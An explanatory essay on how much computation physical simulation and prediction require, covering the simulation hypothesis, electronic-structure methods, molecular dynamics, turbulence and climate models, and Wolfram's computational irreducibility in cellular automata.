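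Bostrom counted only the computation for human brains. He assumed 100 billion people, 50 years per life, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, although his inputs multiply to about ten times that. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate every brain in human history in a tiny fraction of a second.

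Simulating Vazza's coarse Earth for one second takes about 4 × 10^82 operations. That is at least 10^45 times Bostrom's estimate for simulating all human lives so far, even after correcting his arithmetic. If one of Bostrom's operations counts as one FLOP, computers as efficient as an H100 could perform 10^33 of them with roughly the energy humanity uses in a year.

The two estimates differ so much because they are for different simulations. Vazza's simulation covers the whole planet, including the inside of every rock, at a resolution set by its rarest particles. Bostrom would simulate minds and only enough of their surroundings to keep them from noticing anything wrong. He did not estimate how much computation the surroundings would take, saying only that it depends on their extent and level of detail. He also agreed that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible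 without radically new physics. This is why *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which announces a published reply to Vazza, argues that his paper misses Bostrom's basic premise.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that simulating the environment is much harder than Bostrom thinks. As Neukart and colleagues report, she asks what program could recognise which parts of a simulation are conscious, work out what they are about to look at, and fill in the details without creating a visible inconsistency. A programmer also can't simply leave out small-scale physics and still get large-scale events right. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells tens of kilometres wide, and what happens inside a cell affects the weather outside it. Climate scientists replace the missing detail with approximations, and they can tell whether these work by checking them against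 observations.

A step-by-step program also usually conflicts with the symmetries of Einstein's relativity. Vazza describes one way to look for such a conflict, which is to check whether the highest-energy cosmic rays arrive more often from some directions than others. They might if space were a grid of cubes, because a grid does not look the same from every angle.

Hossenfelder's objection applies to Bostrom's argument, but a simulator who only wants to fool people can get around it. Bostrom suggested that the simulator could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an error, or go back a few seconds and run that part again. If a simulated chemist measures the melting point of a new compound, the simulator can make up a plausible number and keep it consistent afterwards. But a made-up number is useless to a real chemist who wants to know the melting point. Bostrom's estimate therefore can't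 be used to estimate how much computation prediction needs, because it leaves out the calculations that a chemist would want the computer to do.

### Whether undecidability rules out simulation

Some physicists argue that no computer could simulate the universe, however large it was. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, base their argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It says that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list, if it is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument goes roughly as follows:

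1. A complete theory of physics would be a finite set of axioms, with mechanical rules for deriving results from them.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the language of this theory have no proof within it.
3. Some of these statements are physical facts, such as exactly which microscopic state a black hole is in.
4. Reality must therefore include something that no algorithm can produce.
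5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave this out.

They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". In support, they list physical questions that mathematicians have proved undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. One is whether a material has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to excite it. Another is whether a system of many particles eventually settles into thermal equilibrium.

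Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replied in December that the argument confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are off in the next round. No program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a computer only has to count neighbours to find the next round, and it can do this for any number of rounds.

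Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Computer scientists call this ability hypercomputation, and Redden notes that nobody has shown it to be physically possible. His reply is a three-page comment by an independent author, but its central point is sound. The original argument goes wrong in its third and fourth steps. Gödel's theorem does not show that the state of a black hole is one of the unprovable facts, and even if it were, a program could reach that state by applying the rules. The undecidable questions about materials don't support the argument either, because the proofs concern idealised systems of unlimited size. For a finite piece of material, the calculation eventually ends, though it may take hopelessly long.

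*Hypercomputation* describes the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, uses a similar principle to define what it means for one universe to simulate another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), his framework allows a simulation to contain a perfect copy of the universe that is running it. These ideas do not contradict Lloyd's limits on how much memory and time are available, because the mathematical theory of computation allows computers unlimited amounts of both.

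### What a useful prediction needs

The computation needed to simulate a system exactly is a poor guide to the computation needed to make useful predictions about it. Astronomers predict solar eclipses decades ahead from the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun, the Moon and the planets. For ten bodies, these amount to 70 numbers, or fewer than 5,000 bits at the precision computers normally use. The bound for the Earth alone is 9.8 × 10^74 bits, and almost all of those bits could change without moving the Moon's shadow by a metre.

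An AI that designs nanobots by calculation would need to predict whether a particular molecule folds into the right shape, or whether two parts stick together. People who worry about such an AI are not worried that it will simulate the planet. Predicting how molecules behave probably takes much more detail than predicting an eclipse, since the answer can depend on individual atoms and electrons. How much more depends on which details affect the answer and how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the molecule. The Bekenstein bound doesn't help estimate this, because it would be the same whether the molecule were easy or impossible to predict.

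## Simulating matter closely enough to be useful

People who design materials, drugs and aircraft can choose how much of the physics to calculate. They can follow every electron, treat each atom as a single particle, or, for air and water, follow parcels that each contain trillions of atoms. A finer description needs fewer approximations but limits the computer to smaller objects. The level of detail also affects which resource runs out first.

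### Electrons in a solid

A solid's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It largely determines the colour of an LED, the light a solar cell can absorb and whether a material is useful in a transistor, so engineers want to know it before making the material. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that determines it. The equation describes the electrons with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. A program can't solve the equation exactly by treating the electrons one at a time, because each electron repels all the others.

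The repeating unit of table salt is one sodium atom and one chlorine atom. Together they have 28 electrons with three coordinates each, for a total of 84. A program that allows only 10 positions along each coordinate has to store a number for each of 10^84 arrangements. At 64 bits per number, this would take up about one part in 16,000 of the 10^90 bits that Lloyd estimated all the matter in the visible universe could hold, and adding two more electrons would exceed that capacity.

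Some of these numbers are redundant. Electrons are identical, so a program can leave out arrangements that differ only by swapping two electrons with the same spin, a magnetic property with two possible values. That still leaves about 10^62 numbers, nearly a trillion for every atom in the Earth. A machine with a million times the memory could handle only two more electrons. The repeating unit of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons.

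Physicists therefore solve an easier problem. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space, is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy of a material. On the same coarse grid the density is only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Density functional theory (DFT) uses it in a loop:

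1. Guess the density.
2. Work out the average force that this density and the atomic nuclei exert on one electron.
3. Solve Schrödinger's equation for single electrons under that force.
4. Add up the results to get a new density, and return to step 2 until the density stops changing.

The computation grows as the cube of the number of electrons, N. A program has to keep each electron's state distinct from every other, so it compares about N × N pairs of states. Each comparison covers the whole crystal, whose size also grows with N.

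DFT would be exact if physicists knew the right formula for how electrons avoid one another, but nobody does. The simplest substitute, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as part of a gas of uniform density. A more accurate method, GW, calculates how the other electrons rearrange around one electron and partly cancel its charge. The amount of computation GW needs grows as the fourth power of the system size, N.

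Suppose an LDA calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute on a machine with 128 processor cores. This is roughly a crystal with ten atoms in its repeating unit, counting only the outer electrons, since the inner ones barely change. If GW differs only by the extra factor of N, the times are:

| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
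| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA typically underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. Even a 10% error is enough for a simulation to predict orange light from a green LED. In 2006, the physicists Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared two versions of GW with measurements. The faster version was much better than LDA but still missed some gaps by 20% or more. The full version was often very close, though it was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

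More computer time doesn't remove these errors, because they come from the approximation itself. An LDA calculation that runs for a year on a finer grid has less numerical error but still gives the wrong band gap. A physicist who needs every band gap to within 1% therefore cannot get it from either method.

Such calculations are still useful for narrowing a list. A company with 1,000 candidate materials of 100 electrons each can screen them all with LDA in 17 hours, check the best 100 with GW in a week, and then make the best five in a laboratory. The first calculation only has to be accurate enough to keep the good candidates on the list.

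The exponents in the table describe particular methods, and other methods can have lower ones. Schade, Kenter and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem*, calculated the electronic structure of virus spike proteins in systems of up to 83 million atoms on 4,400 AI chips. At the table's cubic rate, the largest calculation would have taken a single 128-core machine about a trillion years, even counting only one electron per atom. Their method replaces one large matrix, a grid of numbers that describes how the electrons interact, with many small ones that each cover a local neighbourhood. This works when distant electrons hardly affect one another. It makes larger systems practical to simulate, but it doesn't correct errors in the equations it solves.

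Researchers have also made progress on molecules for which DFT is unreliable. One is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. It is a popular target for future quantum computers. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) reports that a Chinese team won supercomputing's best-known prize for solving a standard version of the FeMoco problem on a conventional machine. This version aims to treat the interactions among a chosen group of electrons fully and the others only approximately. The program ran at 1.456 × 10^18 FLOP/s in high precision on 20,480 nodes, the individual computers within a supercomputer. The exponential growth remains, but the result shows that the 10^84 numbers in the salt example are a poor guide to what a good method needs. Most of those numbers describe arrangements that are very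 unlikely or that a program can reconstruct from a smaller set.

Memory limits exact solutions by the direct method to a few dozen electrons at most. The total amount of computation limits DFT and GW, though a buyer with enough money could raise that limit. If the 128-core machine draws one kilowatt, the GW calculation for 10,000 electrons uses about 170 gigawatt-hours, half of what Frontier would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such machines could finish the GW calculation in two years if the work divided evenly.

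### Molecules in motion

To find out whether a protein folds or two parts stick together, a chemist mainly needs to know where the atoms go. Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a ball that obeys Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. The forces come from a formula called a potential. In the simplest potentials, a chemical bond acts like a spring with a fixed stiffness. The program calculates the force on every atom, updates the velocities, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. Most forces fade quickly with distance, so the work per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

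The time steps must be very short because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). Longer steps would miss the vibration, and the simulation would soon become unstable. *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) points out that simulating one nanosecond takes a million one-femtosecond steps. Many proteins need a millisecond or longer to fold, which takes at least 10^12 steps that must be computed one after another.

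An ordinary computer is too slow to simulate a few thousand atoms for a millisecond. *Markov State Models for Tracking Reaction Dynamics on Catalytic Nanoparticles* (2026) describes a simulation of a metal particle covered in hydrogen, 4,939 atoms in all. One machine with 64 processors simulated 6.7 nanoseconds a day, using half-femtosecond steps. At that rate, a millisecond would take about 400 years.

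Graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) presents a program that processes a median of 109 million atom-steps per second on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a GPU sold for gaming. An atom-step is one atom moved forward by one step. For 5,000 atoms, a millisecond takes 5 × 10^15 atom-steps:

time = 5 × 10^15 ÷ (1.09 × 10^8 per second) = 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 17 months

energy = 4.6 × 10^7 seconds × 575 watts = 2.6 × 10^10 joules, or 7,300 kilowatt-hours

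Nvidia rates the GPU at 575 watts, so a 17-month run would use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours. An American household uses that much in about eight months, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it costs $730. Few research groups would be put off by the price, but most would mind the wait. The run would probably take longer than 17 months, because 5,000 atoms are too few to use such a GPU fully. For the same reason, adding a second GPU would hardly speed up the simulation.

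Extra GPUs do help with large systems. The same program handled 15.1 million silicon atoms at 142 million atom-steps per second, or about nine steps per second. At that rate, simulating a millisecond would take over 3,000 years. Dividing the atoms among a thousand GPUs could in principle reduce this to three or four years. Each GPU would then have only 15,000 atoms, and dividing them further would gain little.

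The fastest machines for this work use chips designed specifically for it. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research introduced in 2021, simulates on the order of 100 microseconds a day, so a millisecond takes it about ten days. It computes each step in a few microseconds of real time. The speed of light limits how much faster this approach can get. If a signal has to cross a one-metre machine at every step, each step takes at least 3.3 nanoseconds. A trillion steps would then take at least 56 minutes, and a full second of simulated time would take over a month.

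All these figures are for fairly simple potentials, and better accuracy requires much more computation. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) reports that ten steps with a large machine-learned potential on 22,000 atoms took 8.5 seconds on one supercomputer node with twelve processor units. At that rate, simulating a millisecond would take 27,000 years. Running a one-minute DFT calculation at every step instead would take nearly two million years for only about ten atoms.

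Software also makes a difference. The 22,000-atom simulation took three to six times as long when a Python program controlled it, and *Wisevolve Potential Engine* reports a 3.5-fold gain over an earlier program on ordinary workloads. Improvements like these reduce the computation and time each step takes, but the number of steps is still 10^12.

Researchers can reduce the number of steps in several ways. One is coarse-graining, which treats groups of neighbouring atoms as single particles. *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* estimates that this extends the simulated time more than a hundredfold. Another is to lower the energy barriers that molecules have to cross, so that rare events happen sooner. Both methods change the forces, so researchers have to check that the results still match the real molecule.

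It also helps if the event of interest happens often. *Markov State Models for Tracking Reaction Dynamics on Catalytic Nanoparticles* follows hydrogen atoms as they move on a metal surface. Tracking 100 atoms for 2 nanoseconds yields 200 nanoseconds of hydrogen motion. In a test on a particle with 1,196 hydrogen atoms, moving between two types of facet took about 0.119 nanoseconds on average, so a simulation of a few nanoseconds captures many such moves. Changing how the program controlled the temperature altered this estimate by less than 2%, and the estimate for another process by about 9%.

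Waiting time is therefore the main constraint when a designer needs to simulate one small system over a long period. It limits the length of each test much more than the number of tests. A company with 10,000 GPUs running at full throughput could simulate 10,000 different 5,000-atom molecules for a microsecond each in about half a day. It could not use the same GPUs to simulate one of those molecules for 10 milliseconds in that time.

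### Turbulent flow

Aircraft and car designers simulate air as a continuous fluid. They again use Newton's second law, now applied to small parcels of air that push on their neighbours through pressure and drag on them through viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. This gives the Navier–Stokes equations. In a fast flow, large swirls break up into smaller and smaller ones, until they are small enough for viscosity to turn their motion into heat. A simulation that doesn't approximate the turbulence has to include swirls of every size.

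The Reynolds number, Re, measures how strongly the flow's momentum dominates over viscosity:

Re = U L / ν

U is the speed of the flow and L is the size of the object. ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and for air it is about 1.5 × 10^-5 square metres per second. A car 5 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) has a Reynolds number of 10 million.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov worked out the size of the smallest swirls in 1941. A large swirl has an energy of about U² per kilogram and loses it in about the time it takes to turn over, L/U. It therefore passes on energy at a rate of U³/L. In a steady flow, viscosity has to remove energy at the same rate. Only one length can be made from this rate and ν, and it gives the size of the smallest swirls, up to a constant factor:

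η = (ν³ L / U³)^(1/4) = L / Re^(3/4)

The amount of computation follows in three steps:

1. The grid needs cells about as wide as η. That is Re^(3/4) cells in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in total.
2. Air should not cross more than about one cell per time step, so following it along the length of the object takes Re^(3/4) steps.
3. Multiplying the two gives Re^(9/4 + 3/4) = Re³ cell updates.

Simulating the car at twice the speed takes about eight times as much computation. This rule is approximate because it assumes that turbulence fills the whole region and ignores the thin layer of air next to the car's surface, where the smallest swirls follow a somewhat different rule.

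The smallest swirls around the car are about 0.03 millimetres across. A box 5 metres wide around the car needs 5.6 × 10^15 cells and 180,000 steps, which makes 10^21 cell updates. If each update takes 1,000 FLOP, the total is 10^24 FLOP for one-sixth of a second of driving. Frontier could do this in a week at its full rate, using 3.5 gigawatt-hours, or 1% of the energy it would use for the 10^26 FLOP training run.

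But its memory would run out well before energy or waiting time became a limit. Storing three velocity components and a pressure for each cell, at 8 bytes per number, takes 180 million gigabytes. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has 23,536 processors with 216 gigabytes of memory each, according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025). Holding the data for the air around one car would take 35 JUPITERs.

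Car companies want to know the drag, which they can estimate without simulating the smallest swirls. They can use larger cells and a formula for the average effect of the unresolved swirls. With cells one centimetre wide, the same box needs 125 million cells and 500 steps. That takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, which is less than a chatbot uses for a reply and 16 billion times less than the full simulation. A production run would use finer cells near the surface and cover several seconds, but it would still need far less computation than the full simulation. The accuracy now depends on the formula, so engineers test it against wind tunnel measurements.

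### Weather and climate

The atmosphere is also a turbulent fluid, with swirls ranging from thousands of kilometres across down to about a millimetre. Weather models divide it into cells that are kilometres wide and use formulas for everything smaller.

Simulating the atmosphere in kilometre-scale cells is good enough for useful forecasts. *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (赵, 2026) reports that SD3, a model from the Chinese company TianJi, produces a ten-day global forecast with 12-kilometre cells in about 85 minutes on 12 computer nodes. Even if each node draws 5 kilowatts, the forecast uses only about 85 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in three days.

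*SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 730 forecasts from its simulation with the actual weather. It measured the correlation between the forecast and actual patterns of highs and lows over the Northern Hemisphere, relative to the seasonal average. The correlation stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, until day ten. SD3's developers steer the simulation with a weighted mix of several other forecasts, some from AI models, so this result does not come from the physics alone.

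Climate scientists want smaller grid cells because storm clouds affect the climate. Air in these clouds rises in columns a few kilometres wide, and a model with 100-kilometre cells has to represent thousands of these columns with a formula. With cells below about 5 kilometres, the model can calculate much of this motion directly from its equations.

Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computation, rather than sixteen, because the number of layers stays roughly the same. Klocke and colleagues use this cubic rule to compare models with different cell widths, and the last column of the table applies it to the newer models.

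| Model | Cell width | Hardware | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCREAM (2023) | 3.25 km | 32,768 GPUs | 458 | 26 |
| ICON (2025) | 1.25 km | 20,480 GPU-CPU chips | 146 | 146 |
| SD3 (2026) | 1.5 km | 24,576 GPUs | 206 | 119 |
| ARP-GEM2 (2026) | 2.6 km | 110 CPU nodes | 200 | 22 |

ICON, the model that Klocke and colleagues ran on JUPITER, simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land, plants and the flow of carbon between them. Liang and colleagues claim that SD3 surpassed it by simulating 206 days per day, but SD3 has larger cells and a much simpler ocean. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report 0.54 simulated years per day, or 197 days, for a third model, which covers the atmosphere and ocean with cells of around a kilometre. It ran on 37 million processor cores and used AI for some of the small-scale physics.

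ICON's record comes from timing only three simulated hours, which take 74 seconds at that speed. Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing* describes this as fast enough to simulate a decade per month, which assumes that the model can sustain that speed. Longer runs generally use larger cells. ECMWF's *DestinE's Climate Change Adaptation Digital Twin shortlisted* gives about 0.6 simulated years per day for climate runs that span decades, and the next set is to cover 1990 to 2050 with 5-kilometre cells.

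Klocke and colleagues did not publish a measured energy use for the record run, but it can be estimated from the chips' rated power. Each chip may draw up to 680 watts, so 20,480 of them would draw up to about 14 megawatts. At that power, a simulated year would take two and a half days and about 840 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and the network. Thirty years would take 75 days and about 25,000 megawatt-hours, slightly more than a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use on H100 chips at their best efficiency.

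Running the same model on fewer chips takes longer but saves energy. The smallest part of JUPITER that could hold the model was 2,048 chips, which simulated 33 days per day. At that speed, a simulated year takes eleven days and about 370 megawatt-hours. Ten times as many chips made the model only four and a half times as fast, so each simulated year took more than twice the energy. SD3 gained even less, running only three times as fast on eight times as many GPUs. With more chips, each has fewer cells to work on and spends more of its time exchanging data with the others.

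Within each chip, memory speed limits ICON more than arithmetic speed does, because a climate model does only a few operations on each number it fetches. At full scale, ICON moves about 15 million gigabytes per second, roughly half the chips' combined maximum.

Choosing different approximations can save far more. Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026), in *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, used ARP-GEM2 to simulate 124 years, from 1976 to 2099. If each of their 110 nodes draws between half a kilowatt and one kilowatt, a simulated year takes 2 to 5 megawatt-hours. All 124 years would then take less energy than ICON uses to simulate one year at full speed. By the cubic rule, ARP-GEM2's larger cells explain only a factor of nine in that difference.

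Most of the rest comes from what ARP-GEM2 leaves out. It doesn't simulate the ocean and takes sea temperatures from a coarser model. It also assumes that the weight of the air balances the vertical pressure difference, which allows longer time steps. Liang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when grid cells are smaller than 4 kilometres, because it misses the strong vertical acceleration inside storms.

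Yet Saint-Martin and colleagues found that the model's average temperature, rainfall, clouds and winds for 1985 to 2014 matched observations better than those of most of the 40 older climate models they compared it with, though it slightly overestimated rain in the regions they examined. The missing acceleration evidently matters less for 30-year averages than for individual storms. Their run used about 2% of the French weather service's annual computing budget.

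Because the sea temperatures were supplied in advance, the scientists could also split the 124 years into four segments of about 30 years and run them at the same time, which took about two months. A simulation that calculates its own ocean can't be split this way, because each decade depends on the one before.

Finer cells would still help. Liang and colleagues estimate that simulating shallow clouds requires cells of 10 to 100 metres. The next table scales up ICON's record run, assuming that the number of chips grows with the number of cells, the layers stay the same and the larger machine loses no efficiency.

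| Cell width | Power of the chips | Simulated days per day | Energy per simulated year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 km | 14 megawatts | 146 | 0.84 gigawatt-hours |
| 100 m | 2.2 gigawatts | 12 | 1,600 gigawatt-hours |
| 10 m | 218 gigawatts | 1.2 | 1.6 million gigawatt-hours |

At today's resolution, the number of chips and the energy to run them are the main constraints on climate models. At a resolution of 100 metres, a very large data centre could power the chips, but simulating a century would take more than eight years. At 10 metres, the chips would need nearly twice the capacity of all the world's data centres, and a ten-day forecast would take more than eight days.

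## Computational irreducibility and the absence of shortcuts

A weather model has to compute Monday's weather before it can compute Tuesday's. Some systems can be predicted without computing the steps in between. For a planet and its star alone in space, a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now with about as much arithmetic as its position tomorrow. A similar formula for proteins or turbulent air would make most of the computation in a direct simulation unnecessary. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, thinks no such formula exists for most complicated systems.

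### Wolfram's claim

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argued that some physical systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no general shortcut for predicting what they will do. His argument starts from the fact that computers are physical systems. Scientists can predict a system without following every step only if their calculation is more sophisticated than the system's own. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can run any program given the right starting state. No calculation is more sophisticated than that, so scientists can only simulate these systems step by step or watch them.

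Wolfram suggested that computational irreducibility is common in physics, and perhaps the rule. His evidence was indirect. He thought irreducibility was common because scientists study many systems only by simulating them, and know few shortcuts. Researchers had also shown how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres with obstacles in their way, but Wolfram called these constructions "arcane" and said that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only there.

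In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram added the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds roughly that almost any process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. In the book's online edition, he applies this to the brain, suspecting that human trains of thought follow definite rules but seem to obey no laws because they are often irreducible. His 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?* extends the principle to machines. It argues that people and AIs have to compute in order to predict, and that their computations are no more sophisticated than nature's, so they cannot systematically jump ahead.

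In the same essay, Wolfram argues that science still works because every irreducible system also has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of it that someone can predict with limited effort. For example, a schoolchild can calculate the pressure of the air in a bicycle pump from its volume and temperature, even though nobody can follow each molecule.

Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence does not by itself establish irreducibility, the claim that predicting a process must take as many steps as the process itself. Two computers are equivalent in Wolfram's sense if they can run the same programs, however long they take. Given enough memory, a home computer from the 1980s is equivalent to the Frontier supercomputer, even though Frontier is vastly faster. Irreducibility therefore needs a separate proof for each kind of system.

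### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell gets a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram ran all of them in 1981, expecting simple rules to produce simple behaviour.

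*Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata* (2025) writes several of these rules as logical formulas. In words, two of them are:

- Rule 90: a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black.
- Rule 30: if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour.

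Starting from a single black cell, the first four steps are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut because its black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and that sum is odd if exactly one of the two is odd, which is the same condition Rule 90 uses to make a cell black. The cell x places to the right of the centre after t steps is therefore black if the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd, where k = (t + x)/2. If t + x is odd, k is not a whole number and the cell is white.

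Nineteenth-century mathematicians found a quick test for whether t choose k is odd. Write t and k in binary. The coefficient is odd if every 1 in k has a 1 in the same place in t. For the cell 40 places to the right of the centre after 1,000 steps, k is (1,000 + 40)/2 = 520:

- 1,000 in binary is 1111101000
- 520 in binary is 1000001000

Both 1s in the second number have a 1 above them, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, which in binary ends in a 1 where 1,000 ends in a 0, so that cell is white. The test compares ten pairs of digits, while drawing the first 1,000 rows takes about a million cell updates. For a billion steps, the test would need 30 comparisons instead of 10^18 updates.

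Nobody knows a comparable test for Rule 30. Its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and soon looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that the first billion cells of the column include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, a difference of about 50,000. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically give a difference of about 32,000, so 50,000 is unremarkable.

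Wolfram offered $10,000 prizes for each of three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*. The questions are whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes an amount of computation that grows at least in proportion to n. The third question concerns irreducibility. Even if the answer is yes, a much faster method could still exist. Updating one cell at a time takes about n²/2 updates to reach the nth cell, so a method that needed only n operations would be 500 million times faster for the billionth cell.

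Mathematicians have made progress on the first question without settling it. Das (2022), in *Rule 30*, claimed an analytical solution, but *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026) still treats the question as open. It proves that the centre column cannot settle on one colour, whatever finite pattern of black cells Rule 30 starts from. The proof does not rule out longer repeating patterns. Erica Jen had earlier proved that at most one column of a Rule 30 pattern can eventually repeat. In Rule 90, by contrast, the centre column can stay one colour. If Rule 90 starts with a black cell on each side of a white centre, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the centre's two neighbours always match and the centre stays white forever.

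Another paper from the same month, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), rules out simple versions of the kind of shortcut that works for Rule 90. A machine needs only two internal states to carry out the Rule 90 test, because it reads the digits one pair at a time and only has to store whether it has found a mismatch. Using the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column, the paper shows that a machine that could find any cell in the column by reading the binary digits of the step number from last to first would need at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of shortcut could still exist, and the prize questions remain unanswered.

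Some questions about Rule 30 are easy, however. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses set the colours of the first row, every later cell is black with a probability of exactly one half. Each cell either copies or reverses its left-hand neighbour, and the odds stay even in both cases. We can therefore give the odds for step one trillion without running any steps. The proof does not cover the pattern that starts from one black cell, where nothing is random.

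### What has been proved

The best evidence for irreducibility comes from Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program if given a suitable starting row.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that some problems take a certain amount of time however clever the program is. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². If Rule 110 had a shortcut as good as the one for Rule 90, and it worked for every starting row, someone could translate any program into a starting row, apply the shortcut, and read off the program's result almost at once. That would contradict the theorem, so no such shortcut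 exists.

This conclusion is weaker than Wolfram's claim. Translating a program into Rule 110 adds extra steps, so the argument rules out enormous savings but not moderate ones, such as reducing a million steps to a thousand. It also applies only to methods that work for every starting row, and many particular rows are easy to predict. An all-white row, for example, stays white. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Wolfram conjectures that many systems are irreducible without being universal.

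In *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), Jonathan Gorard, then at King's College London and Wolfram Research, tried to prove irreducibility for physical systems instead of automata. His proof can be illustrated with a sealed laboratory in which a computer controls a lamp. Suppose some method could always work out the laboratory's final state in fewer steps than the laboratory itself takes. The computer could use this method to predict, shortly before noon, whether the lamp will be on at noon, and then set the lamp the other way. The prediction would be wrong, so the method cannot exist. In Gorard's own example, a computer aims a cannon to make a particle bounce either up or down off a wedge.

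Gorard assumes a closed, deterministic system that moves between separate states and contains a computer. He says the argument does not apply to quantum systems whose measurements have random results. Even where the assumptions hold, he proves only that at least one such system is irreducible. The laboratory is unpredictable because someone has wired it to make the prediction fail. A protein doesn't contain a computer that receives predictions of how it will fold, so a method that fails for the laboratory could still work for every protein.

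The proof is also more convincing against a single method for all systems than against a separate shortcut for each one. In the second case, the computer would have to contain a shortcut that depends on how the computer itself is built, and Gorard does not show that this is always possible. He concludes that the idea that the universe is a computer simulation could only be tested on past events. That seems too strong, because his theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting particular parts of the universe, such as the next eclipse.

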